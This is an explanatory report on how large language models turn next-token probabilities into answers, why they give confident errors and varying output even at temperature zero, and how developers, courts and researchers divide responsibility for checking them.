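# Random Output and Confident Errors in Large Language Models: What Professional Users Need to Check

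## How a language model turns probabilities into an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people in law, medicine, consulting, research, journalism and software use them to draft, summarize and look things up. Much of the output is correct, but some is false and sounds just as confident, so anyone who relies on it has to find the errors before they cause harm.

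The arithmetic behind this is simple enough to work through by hand. It explains why the same question can get different answers at different times and why a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one, both of which tend to surprise new users.

### One token at a time

Models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token in its model Claude is about 3.5 characters of English. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives life scientists a similar rule of thumb, that 1,000 words take up roughly 1,300 tokens. Models are bad at counting the letters in a word because they receive tokens and have no direct access to the letters inside them, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out.

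The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. A separate, much simpler routine picks one token from this distribution. The program adds that token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a new distribution for the next position. This process repeats until the routine picks a special token that marks the end or the program reaches a length limit.

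The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, with one factor for each token, conditional on everything before it:

$$P(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

Once the routine has picked a token, that token becomes part of the model's input, just like the user's words. If the model has written that a notice period is 30 days, the text that follows will tend to use that figure. It may correctly calculate, for example, that 30 days' notice served on 1 March expires on 31 March. Later tokens can correct an earlier one ("in fact, clause 9 provides for 60"), but the loop does not erase it.

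Most of the leading models of late 2026 also write out reasoning before the answer, often hidden from the user. The same loop generates this reasoning, which Anthropic bills as output tokens. Reasoning gives the model a chance to catch a mistake, but a random choice early in it can also change the final answer.

### From scores to a choice

Suppose a lawyer asks about a client's contract without attaching it, and the model's reply has reached the words "The notice period is". Suppose the next-token distribution gives "30 days" 0.62, "60 days" 0.25 and "90 days" 0.13. (Strictly, the number and the word "days" would be separate tokens, and a real distribution would leave slivers of probability for thousands of other continuations. Treating each phrase as a single token changes nothing that matters here.)

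The function that turns scores into probabilities is the softmax. With $u_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature, it reads:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. At $T = 1$, scores of 1.56, 0.65 and 0 produce the three probabilities above. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, which makes the most likely option even more likely. A temperature of 2 halves the scores, which brings the probabilities closer together.

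Readers can check this with a calculator by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, that means squaring each probability, which gives 0.384, 0.063 and 0.017. Dividing these by their sum, 0.464, gives about 0.83, 0.13 and 0.04.

The program still has to choose a token. It can sample, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities, so "60 days" comes up about one time in four at temperature 1. It can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Engineers also call this temperature zero, because the top token's share approaches 1 as the temperature falls. The formula fails at exactly zero, so the software just takes the top token. Even then, a hosted model's output can vary from one request to the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly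 to changing load on the servers.

Top-p sampling falls between the two and removes unlikely candidates before the draw. It ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold $p$, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples. In the worked example in Google's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps A and B and excludes C. For the notice period, a threshold of 0.8 keeps "30 days" and "60 days", with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29 after rescaling. A threshold of 0.6 keeps only "30 days", so top-p sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding.

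If the contract in fact sets the period at 60 days, the settings compare like this:

| Setting | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 87% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 71% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 70% |

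In this example, greedy decoding is wrong every time, and sampling is wrong most of the time. A higher temperature helps a little, but only because it brings the three options closer to equal probability, at which point sampling would be right one time in three. No temperature changes the order of the candidates, so "30 days" remains the most probable. These settings affect how often the model picks the most probable answer, but not whether that answer is correct. If the contract had provided for 30 days, greedy decoding would have been right every time, and sampling at temperature 1 would have been wrong in 38% of cases.

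The usual reason given for drawing tokens at random goes back to Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019). *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced top-p sampling, under the name "nucleus sampling", and compared it with other ways of choosing tokens using GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, fell into loops. When given a story about talking unicorns to continue, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a real chance of picking a bad one. Top-p sampling did best when quality and variety were scored together.

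That finding concerns open-ended prose, where many continuations are acceptable. Holtzman and colleagues noted that repetition is less of a problem in translation or summarizing, where the input determines most of the output. Variety doesn't help the lawyer either, because a notice period has only one correct value.

Most professional users never change settings such as temperature and top-p, and by late 2026 developers often can't either. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both from their requests whenever the model's reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that any non-default value returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the values but ignores them, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. The model still produces probabilities and chooses from them, but the provider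 controls both steps.

OpenAI also removes access to the token probabilities under the same condition, which is probably the bigger loss for checking. The lawyer sees "30 days" on the screen but cannot see that "60 days" had a probability of 0.25.

### Why a likely wording may be false

The 0.62 is the probability the model assigns to that string of tokens as a continuation of that text, not the probability that the notice period is 30 days.

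A model can word the same answer in several ways, which splits the answer's probability among the wordings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which are different strings but the same answer to a question about the capital of France. This split can lead a model to output a less probable answer. Suppose the candidate answers to a question about a contract were "30 days" at 0.40, "60 days" at 0.35 and "sixty days" at 0.25. Sixty days would have a total probability of 0.60, but greedy decoding would still print "30 days".

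Length also distorts the figure, because the probability of a long sentence is the product of many numbers below 1. "Either party may end the agreement on sixty days' written notice" will usually have a far lower probability than "60 days", though it is just as true. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues group a model's answers by meaning before measuring how much the answers disagree.

Adding up the probabilities of the wordings gives the probability of their shared meaning, which is closer to what the lawyer wants but isn't the probability that the meaning is true. A phrase can get a high probability simply because it is common. If thirty-day clauses appear often in the model's training text, "30 days" will get a high probability after "The notice period is", regardless of the notice period in this contract. Popular misconceptions can also get high probabilities because many people have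 written them down.

### Where the probabilities come from

Training shapes the distribution in two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The model learns that text's mistakes and outdated facts along with its knowledge. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and on signals such as people's rankings of alternative answers.

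Neither stage has the model look up a statement before printing it. Retrieval does something similar by having software fetch documents, through a search or from a database, and place them in the model's input. With the contract in the input, the probability of "60 days" might rise from 0.25 to 0.98 (an invented figure, but the direction is right). That still leaves a 2% probability of a different answer, and the search may have fetched a superseded draft. Sharpton and colleagues describe such tools as relocating the problem of verification, because a model can still misread a source it retrieves.

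Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often its answers are right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with weather forecasts. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, if a model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.62 for each of 1,000 contracts, and about 620 of them do provide for 30 days, the model is well calibrated on that question. Someone who accepts its top answer every time will still be wrong on about 380 of them. Because calibration describes many answers together, even perfect calibration doesn't establish what a particular client's contract provides.

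Abstention means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". It would have been the best reply to the lawyer who forgot the attachment. The loop can produce such a reply, because "I can't tell without the contract" is a string of tokens like any other, and training can make it the likely one.

Training often fails to make a model abstain when it lacks the answer. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three models what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. GPT-5 responded that it had several meanings, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. The researchers attribute this partly to tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

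### Hallucination and confabulation

Answers like these are commonly called hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. The term covers two kinds of failure that need different checks.

A model's answer can contradict a document the user supplied. For example, a lawyer attaches a contract in which clause 9 provides for 60 days, and the model's summary gives 30. Researchers call this a failure of faithfulness, and a reviewer can catch it by comparing the summary with the contract. An answer can also contradict the facts, as when someone asks for the statutory minimum notice period and the model gives a figure that no statute contains. This is a failure of factuality, and the reviewer needs a reliable outside source to catch it.

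If the attached document misstates the law, a faithful summary repeats the error, while a summary that silently corrects it is true but unfaithful. Before checking a summary, a reviewer therefore has to decide whether to judge it by its truth or by its faithfulness to the source. Farquhar and colleagues note that researchers often defined hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source, and that the term has since come to cover a vast range of failures of both truth and faithfulness.

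Some people object that the word "hallucination" makes software sound like a mind. Some writers prefer "confabulation", sometimes as a direct synonym. Farquhar and colleagues use it more narrowly, for fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). In their example, a model was asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model repeats every time because its training data contained them.

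The distinction is useful, but how an error looks to a user depends partly on the decoding settings. Sampling repeatedly from the notice-period distribution produces answers that disagree with one another, while greedy decoding from the same distribution gives "30 days" each time, so the answer looks like settled knowledge. The rest of this report uses "hallucination" as the general term and "confabulation" in its narrow sense.

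A language model's errors differ from ordinary software faults. A spreadsheet formula that points to the wrong cell gives the same wrong total every time, so someone can find and fix it, and a program that cannot open a file will normally display an error message. A language model can answer the same request correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday. In the notice-period example at temperature 1, a person who asks on both days has a three-in-eight chance of getting one right answer and one wrong one, so a successful trial run is weak evidence about the next run. The wrong answer is also hard to recognize because it comes as a complete sentence with a definite number, and Sharpton and colleagues stress that invented content is as fluent and confident as accurate content. The lawyer has to open the contract to find out whether "30 days" or "60 days" is right.

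## Five views of the risk and of who should catch the errors

People disagree about whether someone will always have to check a model's answers against the source, as the lawyer must with the notice period, and about who should do it. Five positions recur in developers' documents, academic papers and court rules. They overlap, and Anthropic appears under three of them, because a company can expect error rates to fall and still require its customers to check. Each position rests on a factual assumption that could be wrong, and the lawyer would need to do something different under each before advising the client.

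### The falling-rate view

Model developers mostly expect engineering to keep lowering the error rate, and think organizations can meanwhile manage errors much as they manage staff mistakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared models with people in May 2025 at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. He argued that if hallucinating means confidently saying something wrong, "humans do that a lot". According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), Amodei relied on internal tests in which models such as Claude 3.5 beat people on structured factual quizzes, and he accepted that models still make mistakes on open-ended questions.

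The comparison has some force because no profession works without errors. Trainees misread clauses, and law firms respond by having a partner read their work, more closely when more is at stake. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the trainee, it seems odd to demand more checking of the model. (A factual quiz is not a trainee's job, though, so Amodei's tests don't settle whether the model does make fewer.)

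OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) offers a theoretical basis for this view. It lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its accuracy was two points lower, but it gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers.

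OpenAI thinks models will never be able to answer every question, because some have no answer that anyone could determine, but it claims they can stop making confident errors. It proposes changing how the main tests score models, so that a confident error loses more points than an "I don't know".

Developers' documents from 2026 report further declines in factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compared a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The new version's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower on each of three sets of difficult prompts, including one of medical, legal and financial questions. Another model with web access graded the answers. OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to provoke errors, so the 60% is a relative improvement on hard cases, and users can't tell from it how often to expect a mistake. A month later,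 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake.

Anthropic similarly describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But the hallucination rate doesn't fall with every release. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on factual questions without letting it look anything up, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

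In the meantime, developers ask users to check more carefully when more is at stake. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, Anthropic warns users against treating Claude as a "singular source of truth" and asks them to scrutinize high-stakes advice and open the web pages that Claude cites. A lawyer who followed this approach would check the notice period, because the client could lose money over it, but might only skim a summary of an industry newsletter. Fewer things would be worth checking as models improved.

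### The built-in-error view

Others hold that errors are inherent in the method and that engineering cannot remove them all. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that any computable language model must answer some questions wrongly, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) adds another impossibility theorem, using a different argument.

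*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the work of Xu and colleagues that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by internal means, including step-by-step reasoning. For professionals, this means that asking the model whether it is sure, or telling it to think harder, may reduce errors but can't be the last safeguard. The paper therefore recommends reducing and managing hallucination instead of trying to eliminate it, and treats retrieval and direct human intervention as indispensable.

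Much of the apparent conflict with OpenAI comes from different definitions of hallucination. Xu and colleagues assume that every question has exactly one correct output and count any other output as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless that is the designated answer. OpenAI counts only confident false answers. A model that always either answered correctly or declined to answer could therefore hallucinate often by the theorem's definition but never by OpenAI's. OpenAI's definition is closer to what worries the lawyer, for whom a wrong "30 days" is much worse than "I don't know".

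The theorem also doesn't establish how often errors occur. A model could give infinitely many wrong answers and still be wrong on only a tiny share of the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but uses this argument to dispute how much it matters in practice.

Philosophers have made a separate complaint that doesn't depend on how often models make errors. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that lying and hallucinating both require some concern with the truth, and that a language model has none because its designers built it to produce text that looks like an attempt at the truth.

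"ChatGPT is bullshit" calls bullshit "hard" when the speaker intends to mislead people about their attitude to the truth, and "soft" when the speaker does not. The paper firmly concludes that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. It makes the charge of hard bullshit more tentatively, because that depends on whether ChatGPT can have intentions, for example through how its makers designed it.

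This directly challenges the comparison with trainees. A trainee who writes "60 days" has normally looked at the contract. A model without the contract in its input produces "60 days" the same way it would produce "30 days", so if the answer is correct, it is correct by luck. Hicks and colleagues also worry that the word "hallucination" leads policymakers to think a model perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

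*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature community site, argues that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent. But it still locates the danger in AI that simulates expertise without logical grounding, which gives the lawyer little reassurance. Developers have a better objection, because they now train models to decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. This training ties the output to the truth to some degree, whether or not that counts as concern for the truth.

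Someone who accepts either the theorems or the philosophical argument would treat every line of output, even from the newest model, as an unverified draft and would check its truth against something outside the model.

### The automatic-checks view

Companies that build retrieval systems and research tools want software outside the model, rather than people, to do most of the checking. The software would fetch good sources and test each claim against them.

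Legal publishers have made this claim most boldly. In 2023 LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations for its AI research product. As worded, the claim covered only whether a link leads to a real document, not whether the document supports the sentence citing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that use retrieval.

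The more defensible version of the view is that software can make errors easy to find. For long documents, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to have the model first copy out the relevant passages word for word and then work from those. After drafting, the model looks for a quotation that supports each claim and deletes any claim without one, leaving empty brackets to mark the gap. Developers can also run the same request several times and compare the answers, since disagreement may indicate a hallucination. And they can explicitly allow the model to answer "I don't know", which Anthropic says drastically reduces false information.

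With the contract attached, such a system would print the words of clause 9 next to "60 days", so the lawyer could compare two lines instead of rereading the contract. Several of these steps have the model check its own work, which the impossibility results give reason to distrust. Quotations are less exposed to this problem because ordinary software can check whether the quoted words appear in the contract.

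Automatic checks also need clean sources, as American legal publishers found in 2023. That June, Judge Castel, a federal judge in New York, sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who had cited invented cases. He attached one of the fake cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first loaded its full text, with hyperlinks that led to other fake cases. Within days the publishers replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers, according to UNC Law Library.

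By June 2026 both publishers were placing a warning above any decision that discussed suspected fake citations, and their policy was not to link those citations. Lexis also planned to explain what kind of fabrication each one was, such as a fictional case name attached to a real citation or an invented quotation attributed to a real case.

A publisher can quarantine a fake case once for all its subscribers, whereas lawyers working alone must each discover the fake themselves. This is probably the best argument for putting the burden on sources and software. However, coverage is uneven. As of 5 June 2026, Lexis had flagged 889 decisions and Westlaw 797, so either at least one of them was missing some or they were using different criteria.

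On this view, the lawyer's main job is to choose tools that show the source passage beside each claim, run a citation checker over the draft, and check whatever the software flags. UNC Law Library, which has no product to sell, also recommends citation checkers, but it recommends finding and reading the case as well.

### The signer-verifies view

Courts and professional bodies have mostly left the duty to catch errors with the person who signs the document or gives the advice, rather than letting software take it over. They differ in how much checking they demand.

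The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the most flexible of the prominent statements. It advises lawyers that competent practice requires an appropriate degree of independent verification, and that the degree depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarize a large number of contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by comparing its summaries with the documents, and found them accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to review every contract by hand. This is close to the developers' idea of managing a known error rate.

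In June 2025, the English High Court was stricter in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or argue in court. Lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI-assisted research have the same duty. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure lawyers comply. It listed sanctions ranging from public admonition to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

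Florida has the newest rule of the three. On 28 May 2026, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, the Florida Supreme Court added to what people represent to the court when they sign a filing. Signers already represented that they had read the document, that there were good grounds to support it, and that they weren't filing it to cause delay. Since 15 June they have also represented that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After giving notice and a hearing, a court can respond to a breach with sanctions including a reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissing the case, and costs or attorneys' fees. The rule covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves.

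Signers vouch for good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification. On a plain reading, a lawyer who cites a fake case has made a false representation even if they sincerely believed the case was real, though the court has discretion over whether to impose a sanction. The Florida Supreme Court adopted the amendment before inviting public comment and took comments until 11 August, so Florida lawyers should check whether the wording has since changed.

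Several of Florida's judicial circuits had ordered filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. In a separate order on the same day, the court's chief justice barred courts from imposing such requirements, so that one statewide rule would replace them. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) points out that lawyers may still use AI and needn't disclose every use, and that the duty to verify authorities predates the technology. Because a fake citation breaches the rule even if the lawyer made it up without AI, a judge doesn't have to decide what counts as AI or which tool produced an error.

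The argument for making the signer check is that someone has to, and the court can question and punish the signer but not the developer or the database publisher, who are not before it. If the signer doesn't check, the work falls on the opposing side and court staff, who gained nothing from the time the model saved.

Outside the courtroom, developers impose a similar duty by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers advice to individuals on legal matters, medical diagnosis and treatment, specific investments and personal taxes, as well as decisions on credit. Before such advice or decisions reach someone who might rely on them, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" them and have the authority to change them. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, plus a license where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the accuracy of the result.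 Anthropic's customers must also tell the recipient that AI helped to produce it, whereas Florida's courts may not require filers to disclose their use of AI.

These rules apply differently to the notice-period example. A letter advising the client that the period is 30 days isn't a court filing, so Florida's rule wouldn't apply. *Ayinde* covers advice to clients, but it concerns legal research, and reading a contract may or may not count as research. The general duty of competence behind the American opinion would cover the letter, and so would Anthropic's policy if the client were an individual and the lawyer had used Claude.

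### The limits-of-review view

Requiring someone to check an algorithm's decisions doesn't make the checking effective. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has made this argument against government policies that require human oversight. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm.

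Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Workload is another part. Hindi's *Green* (2025), a University of Michigan news item, relays his remark to the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A lawyer with forty citations to check before a filing deadline is in a similar position.

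Green studied algorithms that governments use in making decisions, not language models. An official who doubts a risk score may have nothing definite to compare it with, whereas the lawyer can look up the number in the contract. That should make a language model's errors easier to catch, but only if the reviewer checks. A reviewer who found no mistakes in the last fifty answers may stop checking, so falling error rates could make human review worse.

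Green and the courts disagree partly about the purpose of a verification rule. A court can argue that its rule assigns responsibility and does not guarantee that every signer will catch every error. Green objects that assigning responsibility to the reviewer takes pressure off everyone else. A contract that makes the "qualified person" responsible for accuracy protects the developer, and a firm can blame the associate who signed, without asking whether anyone could have checked the work in the time allowed.

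Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. A law firm has no electorate, but it could still require the justification and evidence. Before letting associates rely on a model, it could plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers find. If they found only half, the firm would have to change the process or keep the model away from that work, rather than just remind reviewers to be careful.

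### Where the views part

Evidence can settle much of this disagreement, because the views make different predictions about how models, software and reviewers perform. The table lists six disputed questions and the answers the views depend on.

| Question | One answer, and who needs it | A competing answer, and who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Does making the output repeatable help? | Yes. This would make the falling-rate view easier to apply, because one good test would vouch for later runs. | Not by itself. The built-in-error view expects a repeatable model to repeat its mistakes, and the automatic-checks view needs wrong answers to vary if comparing runs is to expose them. |
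| Can developers train confident error away? | Yes, or very nearly, by teaching models to abstain. The falling-rate view needs this in the long run. | Never completely. The built-in-error view needs this. |
| How common is confident error now? | Rare enough to manage with checks in proportion to the stakes. The falling-rate view needs this. | Common or costly enough to justify checking every authority. The signer-verifies view needs this. |
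| What do automatic checks catch? | Most errors that matter, including real sources that don't support the claim. The automatic-checks view needs this. | Too few to replace reading the source. The signer-verifies view needs this. |
| What do people catch? | Most errors, provided they open the source. The signer-verifies view needs this. | Too few under ordinary workloads. The limits-of-review view needs this. |
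| Does checking pay? | Yes, the model saves more time than checking takes. The signer-verifies view needs this if professionals are to go on using models and checking them. | Often not. This would strengthen the limits-of-review view, because people under time pressure would skip the checks. |

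## Whether making the output repeatable makes it reliable

People often set a model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it give the same answer every time it gets the same question. On most hosted services, this doesn't make the output fully repeatable, so a team that has checked an answer once can't assume it will get the same one again. Even where the output is fully repeatable, the model repeats wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

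### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but still have this problem. In an analysis published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of zero.

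The order of the additions can change between two identical requests because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can compute a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals. Other users' text doesn't affect the answer, but the number of other requests affects the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. "Batch-invariant" software avoids this by computing exactly the same numbers for a request whatever the size of the batch.

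In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines quotes and disputes their explanation. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, and got identical results every time. Both groups agree that changing the batch size can change the answer.

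These rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect because the top token is well ahead. They can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know".

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. The other differences came later in the answers.

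Thinking Machines then replaced the routines involved with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix was slower, though. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the fix, or 42 seconds after an improvement to one routine. The company hadn't put much work into optimizing the fix, so a provider could probably make it faster, but repeatable output would likely still be slower than standard output.

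Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied when four small models ran with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, NeurIPS 2025). The set-ups combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 30 competition mathematics problems. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups.

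That is a swing of about three problems, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. The same model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point on a larger mathematics test and 1.7 points on easy coding problems. Switching to a 32-bit format removed nearly all the variation but doubled memory use and running time. The researchers also built a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It was almost as repeatable as full 32-bit and used 34% less memory.

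Reasoning models are more exposed because they write much more before answering, which gives rounding more chances to flip a token, and because their top two candidates are often nearly tied. On the competition problems, the length of the two reasoning models' answers to a given question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens across set-ups. For the two ordinary models it varied by 119 and 211. (Part of that gap comes from the experiment, which let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.)

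All four models are small and old by late 2026 standards, but the output of larger and newer ones varies too. *Jagged Judges* (2026) used language models to judge opposing arguments and repeated each judgment ten times with greedy decoding. Verdicts changed at rates ranging from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. Its verdicts varied on 10 of the 50 prompts, although the same model won overall every time.

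### How one token changes the rest of an answer

The Feynman answers split between two wordings, both correct. A split between "30 days" and "60 days" would matter more, because everything after it, including any letter to the other party, could rely on the wrong number without containing any other mistake.

A model can also appear to defend an early mistake. In the text that models learn from, writers usually give reasons for their conclusions and much more rarely retract them. If an answer opens with "No, the notice was late", the most likely continuation is an explanation of why it was late. The same model might have concluded that the notice was in time if it had worked through the dates first. Reasoning before answering reduces this problem.

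A lawyer who asks a model a question only once may see a competent argument for one side and no sign that the next run might argue for the other. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, repeatedly asked models which side should win a hard legal dispute. A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had favored opposite sides. The expert found no unsound legal analysis, only differences in how the arguments were weighed. One question concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which the law allows only if the restriction is no broader than necessary. In some answers the restriction met this standard and was upheld, and in others it didn't and was struck down.

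The consequences can be larger when the model is part of an agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. Given the same message, one run might ask the customer a question, another might check the account, and a third might recommend passing the case to a person. Each action adds different information to the model's input for the next step, so the runs can differ more as they continue. Even repeatable decoding wouldn't make such an agent repeatable, because web pages and database records change between runs.

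### How often the conclusion changes

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their 500 questions from US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. They changed the names, summarized the facts and the best arguments for each side, and asked each model every question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which runs only at temperature 1, gave conflicting answers on 14 of the 50 questions they tried it on.

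These are 2024 models, and the researchers picked questions that had divided judges, so the rates don't carry over to routine legal work. They probably do apply to questions that could go either way, on which lawyers often want a second opinion. Different models also gave inconsistent answers to different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions got inconsistent answers from all three models, so a question that one model answers the same way every time isn't necessarily easy.

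More recently, *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times with identical settings on two sets of clinical questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient would die within 24 hours. On one set, the model gave exactly the same answer in all five runs for 71% to 75% of the questions, depending on how it received the patient's records. On the other set, it did so for only 30% to 42% of the questions, but its score was identical in all five runs for 70% to 73%, since different answers could receive the same score.

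Open-ended reviews vary more. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) had an AI system review the medication of 190 patients ten times each. A second language model scored the reviews, and the scores were highly consistent (a standard deviation below 0.1) for only 27 patients (14%). The scorer's own inconsistency was only about a fifth as large as the system's, so most of the variation came from the reviews.

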